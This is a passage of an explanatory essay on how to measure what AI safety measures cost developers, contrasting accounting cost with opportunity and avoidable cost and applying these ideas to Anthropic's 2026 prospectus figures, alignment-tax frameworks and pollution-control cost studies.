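# Measuring what AI safety measures cost developers: accounting cost and opportunity cost

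## Accounting cost, opportunity cost and avoidable cost

A safety measure is anything that a developer of artificial intelligence does, or chooses not to do, to reduce harm from its systems at some cost to itself. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which train large AI models and sell access to them, test models for dangerous abilities, screen customers' requests, restrict who may use a model, postpone releases, and assign researchers and chips to safety work. Testing generates invoices and payslips, but postponing a release may lose the company far more money while generating almost no paperwork. Accountants and economists count such losses differently, so the same measure can look expensive by one method and nearly free by the other.

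Late in 2026, statements by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave outsiders a reason to care which method a company uses. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October he defended the company's record by saying that, for the sake of safety, it had held back its model Mythos for four months and turned away firms under Chinese control. In an essay at the end of November he wrote of "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, but that phrase doesn't specify how large the cost was or what it was compared with.

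To check a company's claim about what a safety measure cost, an investor or regulator would need to know what the company spent, what its people and chips would otherwise have done, and what customers would otherwise have paid. Only the spending is in the accounts. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a commentator's blog post, argues that Anthropic's own documents are the only evidence for both the planned start of its next training run and the delay, because nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the real one. The post adds that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. The disclosure is fair evidence that Anthropic moved a date, but it doesn't show what the lost weeks were worth.

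### The three costs

The accounting cost of a measure is the spending recorded for it in the developer's books at the prices paid, such as wages, fees to outside testers and computer rental. Its opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative the developer gives up by using money, staff, chips or time for the measure. The economist Ronald Coase explained the distinction to accountants in a series of magazine articles in 1938, which Buchanan and Thirlby reprinted in *L.S.E. Essays on Cost* (1973). Thirlby's *Subjective theory of value and accounting cost*, in the same collection, calls the difference fundamental. Economists of his school use "cost" to mean a future opportunity that a choice displaces.

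Coase gave an example of a firm that would make the wrong decision by relying on its accounts. The firm has a long-term contract to buy a material at £10 a ton and has more than it needs. The market price is £18 and selling costs £1 a ton, so it could sell its surplus for a net £17 a ton. A customer offers £300 for a job that takes ten tons of the material and £150 of labour, power and other inputs. At the contract price, the job costs £250 and seems to earn £50. But if the firm refuses the job and sells the ten tons, it receives £170 and keeps £70 after paying the £100 it owes its supplier either way. Counting the forgone £170, the job costs £320, so accepting it leaves the firm £20 worse off.

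A developer that rented chips on a long contract may have paid little for its compute, the chip capacity used to train models, run experiments and serve customers, but that rent is no guide to what an hour of compute is worth today. If customers want more compute than the developer has, the developer is capacity-bound, and every hour given to safety work displaces another use. The relevant figure is then the shadow price of compute, the profit one more unit would add, regardless of what the developer paid. The shadow price can exceed the rent or fall far below it. Cato Institute's *Economists and Accountants*, restating Coase, notes that materials with no other profitable use have an opportunity cost of zero, apart from any cost of storing them. Similarly, a safety team's use of chips that would otherwise stand idle overnight has an opportunity cost near zero, even though the accountants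 charge the team for them.

Avoidable opportunity cost is the part of the opportunity cost that the developer would escape by dropping the measure. Calculating it requires a baseline, which is what would happen without the measure. Coase advised counting only the costs and receipts that a decision changes. He applied this rule to wear on machinery. Suppose a machine worth £100 will fall to £80 over the year if it stands idle and to £75 if the firm uses it. Using it costs £5, because the other £20 would be lost anyway, although a bookkeeper would usually charge the full £25 to the year's work.

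The rule also excludes sunk costs, which are spending already made or committed that no present decision can recover. The measured cost therefore depends on when it is measured. Coase observed that how much costs vary with a decision depends on how much notice the firm has. A developer choosing next year's safety programme can still avoid the cost of hiring for it, but a month into the programme it has signed the contracts and can no longer avoid most of that spending. Both figures are correct for their dates, so a company that quotes a cost ought to give the date too.

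### The general formula

All of this fits in one line:

**Cost of a measure = expected discounted profit without the measure − expected discounted profit with it.**

"Expected" means an average over the possible outcomes, each weighted by its likelihood. "Discounted" means that a dollar next year counts for less than a dollar today, because a dollar today can earn interest. At 10 percent a year, $11 million due in twelve months is worth $10 million now. A safety measure that only moves profit from this year to next therefore still has a cost, and the cost of a delay has to be calculated separately.

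Coase was wary of reducing such a calculation to a single number. Two managers with the same forecasts may choose differently because one will risk more for a large but unlikely gain, and a good or bad result does not settle whether the choice was right. He recommended several sets of figures, each based on its own stated assumptions about the future. An AI developer may not know what its next model will be able to do or when a rival will match it, so it is more honest to report a range with its assumptions than a single number.

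European regulators have had to apply nearly the same formula. A telephone or postal company under a universal service obligation must serve people it would otherwise drop as unprofitable, and it may be entitled to compensation. EU telecoms law, in *Part A U.K. Calculation of net cost* (2020), defines the net cost of the obligation as the difference between the company's net cost of operating with it and without it. Regulators must work out which costs the company would have chosen to avoid without the obligation, and must account for the benefits it gets from its position, including intangible ones. The law makes the national regulator, not the company, responsible for verifying the figure.

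The hard part for postal regulators was setting the baseline, which they call the reference scenario: the same company, run as it would choose to run without the obligation. In *Net cost calculation and evaluation of a reference scenario* (2012), ERGP, the joint group of European postal regulators, reported that most of its members had no established way to judge such a scenario and little precedent to follow. They did agree that the calculation must not reward a company for inefficiency, so the scenario has to assume an efficient operator. The same caution suits AI. If a developer spends six weeks on a safety test that a better-organised company would finish in two, it has lost six weeks, but the test required only two. ERGP also cited earlier guidance that the uncertainty does not prevent a meaningful estimate. That seems right, provided that whoever makes the estimate shows the reference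 scenario along with the result.

For a safety measure, the difference in profit has four parts:

**Cost = avoidable outlays + value of diverted staff and compute + lost contribution margin − commercial benefit.**

Avoidable outlays are payments that the developer would not have made without the measure, such as a fee to an outside laboratory that only the safety team wanted. Diverted staff and compute are resources that the developer would have had anyway and would have used for something else. Their cost is the value of that other use, not the wages or rent paid for them. Contribution margin is the revenue from a sale minus the costs that arise only because of that sale, which for an AI model are largely the cost of the compute used to answer the customer's requests. A developer that loses $10 million of sales and saves $4 million of compute by not serving those customers has lost $6 million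 of contribution margin. Press reports and company statements often cite lost revenue, which overstates this part of the cost whenever serving a customer costs anything.

Commercial benefit is the easiest part to forget. ERGP listed many advantages that a postal company may gain from its obligation, including a stronger brand and a better bargaining position with regulators, politicians and its own workforce. An AI developer with a reputation for caution may gain all of these. Safety work can also improve the product itself. Jan Leike, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), gives an example from OpenAI in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3, to follow instructions. On average, human evaluators preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the original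 GPT-3 with 175 billion. Leike adds that this comparison leaves out content restrictions, which may make a model less useful.

Benefits to a company's reputation are much harder to measure. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's shares rose on the news of its November delay. But Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the stock the same day, so the rise is weak evidence that investors thought the delay was good for business.

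Anyone filling in the four parts should avoid counting the same loss twice. If a safety team borrows engineers who were finishing a product, and the product comes out late, the value of the engineers' time already includes the sales lost to the delay. EU law requires regulators to cost each element of universal service separately for this reason.

### A test booked at $20 million

A hypothetical developer runs a safety test on a new model and records a cost of $20 million. Of this, $12 million is wages for staff it would employ with or without the test. The other $8 million goes to an outside firm for testing that customers would have required anyway before buying. If the staff had not worked on the test, they would have done other work worth $18 million to the developer. For simplicity, the test delays no sales and brings in no new customers.

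| Item | Accounting cost | Avoidable opportunity cost |
|---|---|---|
| Wages of staff kept on either way | $12 million | 0 |
| Outside testing that customers require anyway | $8 million | 0 |
| Other work the staff would have produced | 0 | $18 million |
| Total | $20 million | $18 million |

The general formula gives the same result. The developer pays $12 million in wages and $8 million for testing whether or not it runs the test. If it runs the test, it forgoes extra work worth $18 million, so its profit is $18 million lower.

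The two totals share no component, so neither is a rough estimate of the other, even though they are close. The developer would have spent all the money in the accounting figure anyway, and its books record none of the avoidable figure. Small changes in the facts would make the totals differ much more. If the staff's other work had been worth $3 million, the avoidable opportunity cost would be $3 million and the accounting cost would still be $20 million. If the developer had hired the staff only for the test and would otherwise have employed nobody, their wages would be avoidable, no other work would be lost, and the avoidable opportunity cost would be $12 million.

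The example also shows the difference between opportunity cost in the broad sense and its avoidable part. The $8 million paid for outside testing could have bought something else, so the broad opportunity cost is $26 million. The avoidable part is only $18 million, because customers demanded the testing and dropping the safety measure would not have freed the $8 million. If the customers had not cared about testing, the avoidable part would also be $26 million. If the developer considers cancelling the test when it is half done, the staff have already given up about half of their other work, so cancelling would save only about $9 million.

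An auditor could quickly confirm the $20 million from payroll records and the testing firm's invoice. It would take longer to check whether customers would have insisted on the testing, but sales contracts and customers' purchasing rules would show this. Hiring plans from before the decision would show whether the developer meant to keep the staff. The $18 million is the least certain figure. The best evidence for it is a project plan that the developer wrote before anyone proposed the test, with an estimate of value that managers had used for some other purpose. An estimate made afterwards, by a company that wants to show how much it sacrificed or how little it lost, deserves much less trust.

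### Inframarginal effects

Economists describe the last units a firm uses or sells as marginal, because a small change affects them first. The earlier units are inframarginal and are usually worth more. Many estimates of the cost of safety mistakenly treat marginal units as inframarginal, or the reverse.

The opportunity cost of diverting research teams to safety work depends on which projects they give up. Consider a developer with ten teams, whose projects are worth $1 million, $2 million and so on up to $10 million. If it moves one team, it will choose the one with the $1 million project. If it moves five, and again picks the least valuable projects, it gives up 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = $15 million. Multiplying the value of the first team's project by five would give only $5 million, while assuming that half of the teams produce half of the $55 million total would give $27.5 million. Pledges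 that state safety effort as a share of compute or budget can mislead in the same way as the second estimate, since half of the teams here account for only 27 percent of the value. If the safety work needs the five strongest teams, the cost rises to $40 million.

Coase made the same point with a table of production costs. The fifth unit of output adds £5 to a firm's costs, but five units cost £35 in total, not £25. The tenth unit adds £13, but ten units cost £90, not £130. Multiplying the cost of the last unit by the number of units can therefore understate or overstate the total. For diverted chips or staff, it usually understates the cost of a large diversion, because a sensible manager gives up the least valuable uses first and each further unit diverted is worth more. For a small diversion, the error is small enough to ignore.

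The cost of withholding a product, by contrast, is easy to overstate. Suppose a developer withholds a new model that would have brought in $100 million in a quarter and cost $50 million to serve. Most of the intended buyers stay with the company and spend $70 million on its older models, which cost $28 million to run. The contribution margin falls from $50 million to $42 million, so withholding the model has cost $8 million. Reporting the $100 million in forgone revenue as the cost would overstate it more than twelvefold. Sales of a new model that would otherwise have gone to the same developer's older models are called displaced sales, and they make up a large part of any established company's sales of a new product. Only the marginal buyers, those who pay more for the new model or who would not have come without it, add to profit.

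A developer short of computing capacity may lose even less, since it can use the chips that would have served the withheld model to serve other customers. But the loss may be larger than estimated if a rival offers something better in the meantime, because a customer may then move its whole account, including purchases of older models that the developer had expected to keep. Leike notes that businesses that reach models through an API, which connects their software to the developer's, can switch suppliers particularly easily. He recalls that OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, and that people adopted those two more widely. The products also differed in other ways, and *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* treats the case only as a correlation. It is still a reason not to assume that customers will wait for a withheld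 product.

Adding up estimates for individual safety measures also does not reliably give the cost of the whole programme. Much of a developer's spending is a joint cost, which serves both safety and the product and has no uniquely correct division between them. For example, an engineer who stops a model from inventing facts makes it both safer and easier to sell. Coase illustrated the problem with a department store that makes a profit of £520. He asked how much profit the store would lose by closing each of its four departments alone, and found losses of £460, £430, £485 and £310. These total £1,685, more than three times the store's profit, because each department brings customers to the others and shares their overheads. With safety measures, the sum can also be too low. If two tests run at the same time and either would delay a release by a month, dropping only one saves no time, so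 each appears to cause no delay, but dropping both saves a month. Anyone giving an estimate therefore has to state whether it covers one measure, with the rest in place, or the whole programme.

### Why the choice of measure matters

Writers on AI safety mostly discuss these costs as a "safety tax" or "alignment tax". Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, take the term "safety tax" from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and define it as the marginal cost of deploying a system aligned with human values over an equivalent unaligned one. *Alignment tax*, an entry on the online forum LessWrong, says that in the worst case, making a system safe destroys all of its performance. It credits Christiano with two responses: developers can be willing to accept the tax, or researchers can find ways to lower it.

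The safety tax is measured against an equally capable system that is not safe, while avoidable opportunity cost is measured against what the developer would otherwise have done, so the two can differ. In the example above, an equivalent system without the outside testing would have cost $8 million less to bring to market, and the safety tax includes that amount. Avoidable opportunity cost excludes it, because no customer would have bought the untested system. Engineers comparing techniques may well want the safety tax, but finding out what a company sacrificed requires the avoidable opportunity cost.

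Leike splits the tax into three parts: a performance tax, when the safer model does worse at some task; a development tax, which covers researchers' time, compute and payments to people who rate the model's answers; and a time-to-deployment tax, which is the time it takes to make a trained model safe enough to release. He calls the loss from each day of delay a commercial opportunity cost, if customers are willing to pay for the unaligned model. A developer's accounts would mostly capture the development tax. His rough guess was that InstructGPT cost 5 to 20 percent as much to develop as GPT-3. The same work delayed release by about nine months, which later fell to about three as OpenAI reused data and code. Accounts do not show what those months were worth.

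How large the tax is can decide whether a policy helps or harms. Jensen and colleagues model companies that race to build a powerful AI system. Each buys compute and divides it between performance and safety, according to two equations:

performance = B × (compute for performance)^β

safety = A × (compute for safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

A and B stand for how productive the company is. The exponents α and β describe how quickly safety and performance grow with compute. θ describes how much harder a system becomes to make safe as it performs better. A high θ means a large safety tax, while a θ near or below zero means a small tax or none. θ may be that low where the market rewards only safe products. The paper's example is self-driving cars, which few people would buy if they were not safe.

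The paper then considers what happens to safety if compute becomes more expensive for everyone. Multiplying both kinds of spending by the same factor c multiplies safety by c^(α − θβ). If θ is greater than α/β, the exponent is negative, and companies that cut back on both become safer, because they lose performance faster than they lose the means to control it. If θ is smaller, the same price rise makes them less safe. With α and β both at one half, the turning point is θ = 1. The paper explores chosen values of θ rather than estimating it from any company's costs, so the model doesn't show whether real developers are above or below the turning point. In the model, an official who misjudged the tax could raise the price of compute to improve safety and reduce it instead.

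Errors in measuring costs can also change which safety measures a developer adopts. Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, often reasons with the safety-usefulness tradeoff model, which it describes in *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*. In this model, a developer is willing to give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety, and it chooses the measures that provide the most safety per unit of usefulness lost. People who want more safety can either invent measures that provide more of it for the same loss of usefulness or persuade the developer to give up more.

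Suppose that such a developer compares the $20 million test with a filter that blocks risky requests. On an agreed scale, the test removes 9 units of risk and the filter removes 12. The filter costs $4 million to build and run, but it also turns away legitimate customers worth $26 million in contribution margin. By accounting cost, the filter removes 3 units of risk per million dollars and the test removes 0.45. By avoidable opportunity cost, the ranking reverses: the filter costs $30 million and removes 0.4 units per million, while the test costs $18 million and removes 0.5. A company that budgets by accounting cost will tend to favour measures that reduce sales or delay schedules, because its accounts do not show those costs, over measures that require paying staff.

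Usefulness need not be measured in money. One definition, from Redwood Research, is the developer's "effective serial speed", the rate at which it progresses towards its goals compared with the rate it would reach if it ignored the risk that its own AI might do harm. A safety measure might then be equivalent to slowing all the developer's staff and compute by 20 percent. This definition counts diverted resources directly, without a price for each. Converting the slowdown into dollars still requires estimating what a month of progress is worth, and for a developer in a close race, that value may account for most of the cost.

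The model is meant for only two situations. In one, the developer shares the concerns of the people pressing for safety but has to hurry, perhaps because a less careful competitor is a year behind. In the other, the developer is less concerned than they are, but will make concessions up to a certain total cost and lets them choose which. An employee who can credibly threaten to quit may be able to get this kind of agreement, and will ask for the measures that add the most safety within the limit. In both situations, someone who understands the risks chooses measures by safety per unit of cost, so a better estimate of cost leads to a better choice.

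When pressure comes from regulators, the public or poorly informed staff, the developer instead tries to satisfy whoever is pressing it. Redwood Research considers these cases plausibly the more important ones. Cost to the developer is still one important predictor of what it will agree to, but it may not explain most of the outcome. The outcome also depends on how easy the demand is to understand, which groups happen to like it, and whether outsiders can verify compliance. A measure that would provide more safety at a lower avoidable cost can lose to one that legislators find easier to write into law.

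## What Anthropic's 2026 accounts show about the cost of safety

Anthropic published its accounts in the autumn of 2026 because it wanted to sell shares to the public, and US law requires a prospectus first. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), of 26 October, gave results for the first half of the year, and an amendment on 2 November added the third quarter. These interim results are unaudited, as Rijo noted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). A "filed" figure is therefore one that Anthropic reported at its own legal risk but that an auditor may not have confirmed. Even so, the filing is a good test of how much can be learned about the cost of safety from a developer's accounts.

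### Where safety spending appears in the accounts

Anthropic has three main categories of cost, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Cost of revenue covers running Claude, its family of AI models, for paying customers. Research and development (R&D) is mostly compute for training and research, plus the company's own use of Claude. Sales and marketing includes the fees Anthropic pays to cloud companies and other partners that resell Claude.

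The table gives the main amounts for the first half of 2026, and its last column shows whether each was filed, estimated or calculated by simple arithmetic. The filed amounts come from Tom's Hardware and from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026).

| First half of 2026 | Amount | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $16.29 billion | Filed |
| Operating loss | $0.69 billion | Filed |
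| All operating costs | $16.98 billion | Revenue plus operating loss |
| Compute and infrastructure, all uses | $8.95 billion | Filed |
| Serving customers (cost of revenue) | $2.38 billion | Filed |
| Sales, marketing and partners' fees | $3.2 billion | Filed |
| Compute for free access to Claude | At most $0.64 billion | Tom's Hardware's estimate |
| Compute for training, research and internal use | At least $5.93 billion | Tom's Hardware's estimate |

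Adding up the rows would count some spending twice. Compute is something Anthropic buys, while serving customers and selling are purposes it buys things for, and all three categories include spending on compute. Serving customers took at most 27 percent of compute spending, and the share could be lower because cost of revenue may include expenses other than chips.

Readers can mistake press estimates for filed figures once other outlets repeat them. Tom's Hardware added up the computing contracts named in the October filing and got $782 billion to $807 billion. It labelled the sum as its own because Anthropic had left the total blank. Rijo reported that the amendment a week later gave a total of about $895.4 billion, which also includes contracts signed since September. The estimate of $5.93 billion for training, research and internal use may be more accurate, but it too is not a filed figure,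 since it was calculated by subtracting other rows.

None of the three categories isolates safety. The salary of a researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities would normally fall under R&D, and the compute that screens customers' requests would normally fall under cost of revenue. Reuters reviewed a confidential draft of the prospectus in September. Drawing on that review, The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that Anthropic did not disclose its spending on safety research and described the returns on it as unclear. Press accounts of the public version don't mention a figure either. In the draft, Anthropic acknowledged an opportunity cost without quantifying it, telling investors that safety research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers. The accounts also have no line for lost time, although The Indian Express'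 *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that the company disclosed it had delayed training a powerful model over security concerns.

Without a published total for the cost of safety, a company can describe its sacrifices differently to different audiences. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, judged that Anthropic was playing down its willingness to pay real costs for safety when it addressed investors. Yet Amodei wrote of costly delays in the essay he published at the end of November, a month after the filing. The two accounts may be compatible, but the prospectus contains no figure that readers could use to check.

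Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year, but TheWrap's *Anthropic Reveals $80.7 Billion Loss, $16.3 Billion in Revenue in IPO Filing* (2026) attributes about $72.4 billion of it to the rising value of debt and other agreements that investors can convert into shares. Safety spending as a share of the company's costs should therefore be calculated using the $16.98 billion of operating costs, not the net loss.

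### Building a safety figure from outside

An analyst can still try to estimate the cost of safety by finding how much compute and how many staff Anthropic has, then assuming what share of each goes to safety. But almost every step needs an assumption that the accounts don't support.

The compute calculation starts with the filed $8.95 billion. Subtracting $2.38 billion for serving customers and $0.64 billion for free access leaves the $5.93 billion for training, research and internal use. This assumes that cost of revenue is all compute and that free access used as much compute as it could have. If free access used none, the remainder would be $6.57 billion, about 11 percent more, which is a small error compared with what follows.

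Anthropic's September 2026 post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measures of AI development, including how a developer allocates its compute. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 6 percent of the compute Anthropic used for AI R&D went to safety work during a sample week from 13 to 20 July. Six percent of $5.93 billion is $356 million.

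That figure uses one week to represent six months, and the week began about two weeks after those six months ended. Anthropic's use of compute was changing fast. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) gives compute and infrastructure costs of $18.81 billion for the first nine months, so the third quarter cost about $9.86 billion, more than the first half. A large training run in July would have lowered safety's percentage for that week even if the safety teams had used as many chips as before.

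The calculation also assumes that "AI R&D" in Anthropic's post covers the same work as the remainder that Tom's Hardware calculated, but that remainder includes internal use of Claude that may be unrelated to research. The calculation applies the average price to every chip, although Anthropic rents several kinds of chip from several suppliers and pays more for capacity bought at short notice, which it bought on a large scale in the third quarter.

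Sources disagree about what a second percentage from the same post measures. Mint reports that safety's share was about 12 percent for "AI-driven" R&D, the part of the research that AI systems themselves carry out, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reads it the same way. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) takes the 12 percent to be AI-driven R&D's share of all R&D compute, in which case it isn't a measure of safety. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, wrote more loosely that 6 to 12 percent of the company's computing resources went to "safety monitoring". Applying 12 percent to all $8.95 billion would give $1.07 billion, three times the first estimate. Until the meaning of the 12 percent is clear, analysts should use the 6 percent.

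Business Today reports that Anthropic calls its estimates conservative and warns against treating compute as a full measure of safety investment, because some safety research depends more on people than on chips. An analyst therefore also needs a figure for staff.

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that headcount had grown by about 170 percent in a year, which implies roughly 2,000 employees a year earlier. If headcount grew at a steady percentage rate, the company had about 3,200 employees at the end of March, the midpoint of the half-year. Using the September figure would overstate the staff for that period by about two-thirds.

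The prospectus figures don't give the share of employees who work on safety, or what each one costs. Subtracting cost of revenue, sales and marketing, and research compute from total operating costs leaves at most $5.5 billion, or about $1.7 million per employee for six months. That can't be ordinary salary and presumably includes pay in shares, offices, legal fees and other overheads, so it doesn't show what a safety researcher costs. The staff shares and costs per employee below are therefore assumptions that readers can replace with their own, chosen only to show how much they affect the estimate.

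| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute to which the share applies | $5.93 billion | $5.93 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Safety's share of that compute | 6% | 6% | 12% |
| Safety compute | $356 million | $356 million | $1,074 million |
| Share of 3,200 employees working on safety | 5% | 10% | 15% |
| Cost per employee for six months | $300,000 | $500,000 | $1 million |
| Safety staff | $48 million | $160 million | $480 million |
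| Total | $404 million | $516 million | $1,554 million |

The totals range from 2.4 to 9.2 percent of operating costs. The high case relies on the loosest reading of the 12 percent and is probably wrong, but a careful person might make each of its other assumptions. All three cases leave out fees to outside testers and the compute used to screen customers' requests.

Even a perfect version of this estimate would measure only an accounting cost. Without safety work, Anthropic could have used the chips for something else, but it would still have owed most of the $356 million for compute, because its contracts with Google and Amazon set minimum payments. The Indian Express, citing Reuters, reports that around 80 percent of Anthropic's commitments either can't be canceled or must be paid for anyway.

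Anthropic told investors that customer demand consistently exceeded its compute, so those chips were valuable. Their value can't be measured by average revenue per dollar of compute, however. Tom's Hardware reports an average of $2.08 for the second quarter, which would turn $356 million of compute into $740 million of revenue. Dividing first-half revenue by the cost of serving customers gives $6.84 per dollar, which would make it $2.4 billion. Both averages include customers who would have been served anyway, and they count revenue rather than contribution margin. They also don't show what the next customer would have paid, or whether Anthropic would have given the freed chips to customers at all.

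### Training that serves safety and the product

Some spending can't be correctly assigned to a single category in such a table. After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further on examples of good answers and on ratings of its own answers. The same round of training, using the same chips, software and raters, may teach it to follow a customer's instructions, to admit when it doesn't know something and to refuse to help make a weapon. OpenAI trained InstructGPT this way, so Leike's estimate of its development cost covers work that also led human evaluators to prefer its answers.

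Suppose a developer spends $500 million in half a year on work that everyone agrees is for safety, and another $400 million on training that serves both safety and commercial aims. If it dropped the safety aim, it could leave out the harmful requests and the ratings of how the model handled them, which would save $50 million. If it dropped only the commercial aim, it would save $120 million, so training for safety alone would cost $280 million. The developer could divide the $400 million between the two aims in several ways.

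| Rule for dividing the mixed training | Charged to safety | Total safety spending |
|---|---|---|
| All of it to safety | $400 million | $900 million |
| What training for safety alone would cost | $280 million | $780 million |
| Safety's own $50 million plus half of the shared part | $165 million | $665 million |
| Safety's share of training examples, here one in five | $80 million | $580 million |
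| What dropping the safety aim would save | $50 million | $550 million |
| All of it to the product | 0 | $500 million |

The shared part is $230 million, which the developer would still spend if it dropped either aim and kept the other. Abandoning safety would therefore not save $165 million, even though an equal split seems fair and accounts for the whole amount. Counting training examples ignores how much checking each one needs. An example that teaches a model to refuse may need a biology specialist to check it, while an example about formatting needs almost no checking.

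The $50 million is the relevant saving for deciding whether to keep the safety aim, because Coase's rule is to count only what the decision changes. Calculating the saving still requires a baseline, which is what the developer would do without that aim. A bank or a school is unlikely to buy a model that gives instructions for poisoning people, so a developer that cared only about profit would do some of the refusal training anyway. If it would do all of it, the avoidable cost is zero. The saving also leaves out sales. A model that refuses too many legitimate requests loses customers, and that loss won't appear under training costs, however those costs are allocated.

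If a developer applied the rule to each aim separately, it would charge $50 million to safety and $120 million to the product, leaving $230 million of real spending assigned to neither. Accounts must assign every dollar, so they cannot rely on the $50 million alone. The unassigned $230 million doesn't matter to someone deciding whether to drop a measure, since it stays the same either way. Accountants and decision-makers therefore need different figures, and a company that publishes only one should state which rule it used.

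If mixed training took 5 percent of the $5.93 billion, it would cost $297 million. Charging all of it to safety would raise the compute estimate from $356 million to $653 million without any change in the company's work, assuming that Anthropic's 6 percent doesn't already include it. A rising safety share is therefore weak evidence of greater effort unless the company has kept the same rule for charging mixed training.

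### Spending breakdowns and publication counts

Epoch AI, an outside research organisation that tracks trends in AI, used other data to break down the 2025 spending of Anthropic and two Chinese developers, Minimax and Z.ai. The periods covered differ between companies, so the percentages are easier to compare than the dollar amounts.

| | Anthropic, full year | Minimax, first nine months | Z.ai, first half |
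|---|---|---|---|
| R&D compute | $4,100 million (42%) | $142 million (45%) | $183 million (59%) |
| Compute for serving customers | $2,700 million (28%) | $38 million (12%) | $9 million (3%) |
| Staff | $2,900 million, including other costs (30%) | $48 million (15%) | $72 million (23%) |
| Other | Included with staff | $86 million (27%) | $48 million (15%) |
| Total | $9,700 million | $314 million | $312 million |

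Minimax and Z.ai sold shares to the public in January 2026 and had to publish detailed accounts. For Anthropic, Epoch AI relied on reports in the news outlet The Information, and calls its own estimates "somewhat speculative". It added a projected loss of $5.2 billion to revenue of $4.5 billion to get total spending of $9.7 billion. The Information had reported that training cost $4.1 billion and that gross margin was 40 percent, so serving customers cost the other 60 percent of revenue, or $2.7 billion. The rest went to staff and everything else.

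The draft prospectus later made it possible to check these estimates. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026), which is based on the draft, gives 2025 spending as $7.33 billion for compute and infrastructure and $12.65 billion for all operating expenses. Epoch AI's compute estimate of $6.8 billion was only 7 percent too low, but its estimate of $2.9 billion for everything else was about 45 percent below the draft's $5.32 billion. One likely reason is that the projected loss left out depreciation and perhaps pay in shares. An analyst would look for safety researchers' salaries in this non-compute spending, so the error affects estimates of safety costs. Assuming that safety took a tenth of non-compute spending would give $290 million from Epoch AI's figures and $532 million from the draft's.

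Epoch AI's categories do not list safety separately, and adding a safety category would not measure opportunity cost. The categories show what a company pays for the resources it uses, so a developer that used idle chips for safety research would show the same spending as one that used chips its customers were waiting for.

Counting publications measures output instead. An informal count from January 2026 covered 59 posts on OpenAI's blog, 86 on Anthropic's and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023. Its author gave the titles to a Google language model, which estimated how likely each piece was to concern safety, capabilities or something else. The author then rounded each safety probability to yes or no and fitted a curve to each company's share of safety publications over time. Anthropic's share fell markedly, OpenAI's rose, and DeepMind's seemed to rise slightly.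 The three companies' uncertainty ranges overlapped or nearly did.

The author described the link between the count and what it was meant to capture as doubtful. A post on a company's front page isn't equivalent to a paper in an index, OpenAI seems to publish only its more important work as blog posts, and the method gives every item the same weight. Readers pointed out that Anthropic puts much of its safety research on a separate site that the count missed, which may account for some of the apparent decline. They also noted that developers rarely publish research that improves their leading models, so the total used for comparison with safety research leaves out much of their other work.

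A fall in safety's share of a company's publications doesn't show that the company is doing less safety research. If a developer publishes 20 safety papers out of 40 one year and 30 out of 90 the next, safety's share drops from 50 to 33 percent, but the number of safety papers rises by half. The cost of safety could have risen or fallen, because a short note that took one researcher a week counts as much as an experiment that used thousands of chips for months, and a decision to postpone a model's release may produce no paper at all.

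## What pollution control and drug development show about the two measures

Economists have long compared the cost that companies record for an obligation or a project with its true cost to them. In pollution control, estimates of the true cost of each additional recorded dollar range from under 40 cents to more than $10. In drug development, the fuller cost is nearly twice the recorded spending, and the entire difference is the return that investors could have earned elsewhere.

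### What factories reported

From 1973 to 1994 the US Census Bureau sent the Pollution Abatement Costs and Expenditures (PACE) survey to a sample of manufacturing plants. Plant managers reported what they spent on pollution equipment and on running it, including labour, materials, energy and depreciation. *The Cost of Environmental Protection* (Morgenstern, Pizer and Shih, 1999) explains that the Bureau asked managers to compare this spending with what it would have been without environmental regulation. That baseline is hard to estimate, because a plant might have controlled some of its pollution anyway, to avoid lawsuits or to stay on good terms with its neighbours, and it is unclear whether managers could tell how much.

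Morgenstern and colleagues also wrote out the survey question that managers would have to answer to reveal the true cost. It covers direct outlays, which PACE included, but also savings elsewhere in the plant, cost-cutting inventions prompted by the rules, lost flexibility, other investments crowded out, and the expense of keeping old machines because the rules were stricter for new ones. Few firms have the information needed to answer it.

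Lost flexibility and crowded-out investment make the true cost higher than the reported one, but other savings can lower it. A plant that has to recover chemicals from its waste may be able to reuse them, and a plant that stops a production line to fit a filter can make other improvements during the same stoppage. The economist Michael Porter went further and argued that regulation can prompt enough innovation to repay its whole cost. Most economists were unsympathetic to that claim, and the evidence for it was thin.

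### The true cost of one more reported dollar

Joshi, Krishnan and Lave (2001), *Estimating the Hidden Costs of Environmental Regulation*, used Census data from 55 US mills and interviews with corporate managers and plant accountants to look for pollution costs that steel companies had recorded under other headings. Joshi and Krishnan (2014), *Do Traditional Accounting Systems “Hide” Costs?*, describes the results for a wider audience. Stricter rules on preparing iron ore, for example, led most mills to buy ore in pellets instead. A typical accounting system would record the extra expense under materials rather than as a cost of regulation.

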